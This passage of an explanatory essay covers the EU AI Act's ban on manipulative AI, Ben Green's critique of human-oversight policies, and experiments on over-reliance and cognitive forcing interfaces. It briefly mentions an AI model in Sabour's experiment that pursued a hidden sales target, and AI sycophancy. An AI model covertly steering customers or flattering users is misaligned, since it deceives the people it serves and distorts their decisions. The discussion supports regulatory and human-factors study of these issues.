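The Act's ban on manipulative AI, in *Article 5*(1)(a), already applies. It covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and materially distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision. According to *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, a system falls under the ban only if it meets several conditions at once, including that it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

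The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after it took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement.

A company can break the rule without intending to distort anyone's behaviour, because the rule covers techniques with the "objective, or the effect" of doing so, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The technique must still be of a prohibited kind. The law firm Freshfields reports that the Commission defines purposefully manipulative techniques as those designed to influence, alter or control behaviour, or objectively aimed at doing so, and treats incidental manipulation differently.

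A shop that used an assistant with a hidden sales target, like the one in Sabour's experiment, could plausibly fall under the ban, but a customer who paid slightly too much for a fitness tracker might not have suffered significant harm. A mammography system that makes an error it wasn't designed to make, or a risk score that leads a judge to give risk more weight, would normally fall outside the ban. Sycophancy is harder to classify because it can arise without anyone planning it.

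### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who ran the bail and loan experiment with Yiling Chen, doubts that human overseers provide the protection such laws promise. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws or proposed laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents on controversial risk tools used in criminal justice and in Allegheny County's child welfare system.

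The policies differ in what they require of the person. The EU's data protection law restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Canada requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI. Washington State lets public agencies use facial recognition in certain cases, but only with "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions.

Human oversight policies assume that people can spot an algorithm's mistakes and adjust its output to individual circumstances, but most of the research Green reviews suggests that they cannot reliably do either. If so, Green argues, the policies also make matters worse, because the presence of a person makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable. For example, a benefits office might buy a system that wrongly rejects many disabled applicants and require a clerk to approve each rejection. Even if the clerk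 rarely intervenes, the office can now say that a person made every decision. When a rejection turns out to be wrong, the office and the vendor can blame the clerk.

Green does not want governments to remove the clerk or stop using algorithms altogether. He proposes *institutional oversight*, which has two stages:

1. An agency explains in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. It must provide evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions.
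2. The agency publishes this justification and may use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

An algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy would fail at the first stage, whoever was supposed to supervise it.

The best reply to Green is that an unreliable overseer can still be useful. Call screeners in Allegheny County overrode many mistaken scores, and the most experienced radiologists corrected nearly half of the wrong mammogram suggestions. Removing people also creates problems. An algorithm applies fixed rules even to cases its designers did not foresee, and people affected by automated decisions often cannot inspect or challenge them. Green accepts that these are problems, so he would keep human judgment in many decisions, but he disputes that a person's presence should be enough to make an algorithm acceptable.

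Catching some errors does not guarantee a better result either, because an overseer can also overturn correct output. Suppose an algorithm is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. An overseer who corrects 40 of its 100 errors but wrongly reverses 5% of its correct answers adds 40 right answers and loses 45. She would do slightly better by approving everything. Agencies cannot tell in advance whether their staff will do more good than harm, which supports Green's demand for evidence. But collecting that evidence takes time, and if the algorithm would improve decisions, people are harmed in the meantime by errors it would have prevented.

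### Three ways to make people think

If people check AI output too little by default, a different interface might make them check it more. Doctors use *cognitive forcing functions*, measures that interrupt a quick judgment and prompt a more careful one, such as checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and questions that make them rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people form a general impression of whether an AI is competent rather than make the effort to examine each explanation it gives.

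The analysis covered 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants saw photographs of meals, each with one ingredient much higher in carbohydrates than the rest. They had to pick that ingredient from a list of about ten, then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour.

A simulated AI gave good suggestions on 75% of the meals. On the others it missed the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing the second highest. Participants could see the missed ingredient in the photograph, so they had a chance to notice the mistake.

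Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing designs:

- *Update*: participants gave their own answer, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their mind.
- *Wait*: participants looked at a message that the AI was processing the image for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.
- *On demand*: participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

In two ordinary designs, the suggestion and a short explanation appeared immediately. One also showed the AI's confidence when it was uncertain. Another condition had no AI. Each participant worked under two randomly chosen conditions.

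| Result | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: picked the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: picked the AI's ingredient | not measured | 64% | 48% |
| All meals: picked the right ingredient to remove | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All meals: right ingredient and best replacement | 17% | 35% | 33% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48%. The true rate of copying is probably lower in both cases, because about half the people without AI also picked a wrong ingredient on these meals, and some of them may have picked the same one as the AI. Even with forcing, people found the right ingredient much less often than those who never saw the wrong suggestion.

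Forcing did not improve accuracy across all meals, so participants must have lost elsewhere most of what they gained on the AI's mistakes. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, which gives a rough estimate of how often people picked the right ingredient when it was right:

ordinary designs: (56 − 0.25 × 8) / 0.75 = 72%

forcing designs: (57 − 0.25 × 27) / 0.75 ≈ 67%

People using the forcing designs seem to have resisted more bad advice but also made less use of good advice. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether following bad advice is worse than ignoring good advice. A pharmacist might accept several unnecessary checks to avoid one dangerous dose, but someone sorting holiday photographs would not accept as many to avoid one misfiled picture.

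The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment is not evidence that answering first works better than waiting. The on-demand design may have worked partly because some people never asked for the suggestion and so avoided the AI's influence without thinking harder about its advice.

### Who disliked the designs and who benefited

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, though the differences in average ratings were small. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64). They also trusted the forcing designs less (3.72 against 3.91) and liked them less (3.62 against 3.78), but the differences in trust and liking were not statistically significant.

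The evidence for this trade-off is mainly a correlation. People who trusted and liked a system less did better when its suggestions were wrong. This could mean that an unpleasant interface makes people careful, or that people who noticed more mistakes sensibly trusted the system less.

The researchers also asked participants how much they enjoy mental effort, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*, and split them into two equal groups. Among those who enjoy it more, over-reliance fell from 77% to 57%. Among the others, it fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that cognitive forcing mostly helps people who already do better at such tasks and could widen the gap between the groups.

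The evidence for this unequal benefit is mixed. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who picked the right ingredient by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% in the first group and from 9% to 26% in the second. The groups differed more on the full task, which also required finding the best replacement. Accuracy on that task rose from 2% to 11% in the first group and from 3% to 6% in the second. People who enjoy mental effort also liked and trusted the forcing designs less.

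### How a first answer could help

Working out an answer before seeing the software's can protect people from its errors. Suppose a bookkeeper adds up an invoice and gets £4,180, then sees that the software has £4,810. She had to read the invoice to get her total, and the difference between the two figures gives her a reason to look again. She finds that someone typed two digits in the wrong order. If she had seen £4,810 first, she might have glanced at the invoice, found nothing odd and never learned that her own total would have been different.

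The protection fails if any of these steps fails. Someone who cannot read the invoice has only a guess to compare. Even people who notice the conflict may assume that the software is right, as many did in the simulated drone mission after answering first. Working alone beforehand also failed to protect people in the tissue experiments, although they did not answer first on each labelled sample.

Answering first can also make people too stubborn, because they tend to give a much more accurate adviser too little weight. If the bookkeeper is tired and the software has the right total, sticking to £4,180 will cost her money. Asking for a first answer therefore suits someone who has useful knowledge and can check why she and the system disagree much better than it suits a beginner using a very accurate system.

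### Later tests

The effect of requiring extra effort depends on which step requires it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to review suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions that AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Some participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. This made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions.

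Buçinca's designs made people wait for the AI's advice, answer before seeing it or ask for it, whether or not they then accepted it. Beck's requirement added work only for those who disagreed, so accepting the suggestion was easier. Workplaces can create the same incentive by accident, as Allegheny County may have done by requiring a supervisor's approval to close flagged cases. Asking for a brief reason whether people accept or reject the suggestion would remove this imbalance but take more time.

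A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect in Beck's experiment, which suggests that money does not easily make up for a badly designed task. Attitudes to AI predicted performance best. People who had expressed scepticism about AI in an earlier survey caught more errors and were more accurate overall. The researchers did not assign these attitudes at random, so making people more sceptical might not improve their performance in the same way. Scepticism is also less useful when nearly all the suggestions are right.

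The wider evidence is not encouraging. In the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, attempts to help people rely on AI appropriately helped in seven, did harm in five and had no explicit effect in six. These attempts differed greatly, so the counts do not show how well cognitive forcing works. Twenty of the studies recruited novices, and experts may respond differently. Twenty also used several steps, such as a first answer followed by advice, so much of the over-reliance that researchers measure may occur even after people have given their own answer.

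Giving people evidence about individual cases may help more than requiring extra effort from them. The accuracy ratings that helped AI-trained physicians pointed to particular recommendations to doubt, which a 30-second wait does not do. But the ratings must be accurate, or they will mislead people too.

### Whether these methods protect priorities

None of these tests shows that a method protects priorities as well as factual beliefs. In Buçinca's meal task, the researchers set the priorities in advance by ranking replacements by the harmonic mean of flavour similarity and carbohydrate reduction, which favours options with similar scores on both. A replacement that cuts carbohydrates by 90% but is only 20% similar in flavour gets 0.33, while one that scores 50% on both gets 0.50. Someone with diabetes might reasonably prefer the first, but her choice would count as an error. If the AI led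 her to care more about flavour and choose the second, the change would count as an improvement.

Before seeing a risk score, a judge could write down her estimate of the defendant's risk and the level of risk at which she would detain someone. Recording only her initial decision would not be enough to reveal a change in priorities, because the score can also change her decision by changing her estimate of the risk. If her threshold for detention changed after she saw the score, she would have to find a reason beyond the score itself.

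None of these studies tested that method, and the kidney experiments left it unclear whether making choices beforehand protects people's priorities. Writing down a threshold could also make people stick to a poor one, or pick a number they have never thought about.

The legal rules have a similar gap. Under Article 14, overseers should watch for over-reliance on output, but a judge can be properly cautious about a score as an estimate of risk and still give risk more weight after seeing it. Green's institutional oversight could address this if agencies had to test how an algorithm changes the weight people give to different considerations, as well as how accurate their decisions are. Before a court adopted a bail tool, the agency would record judges' own risk estimates and decisions with and without the score, and publish any change in how they weigh risk against liberty.
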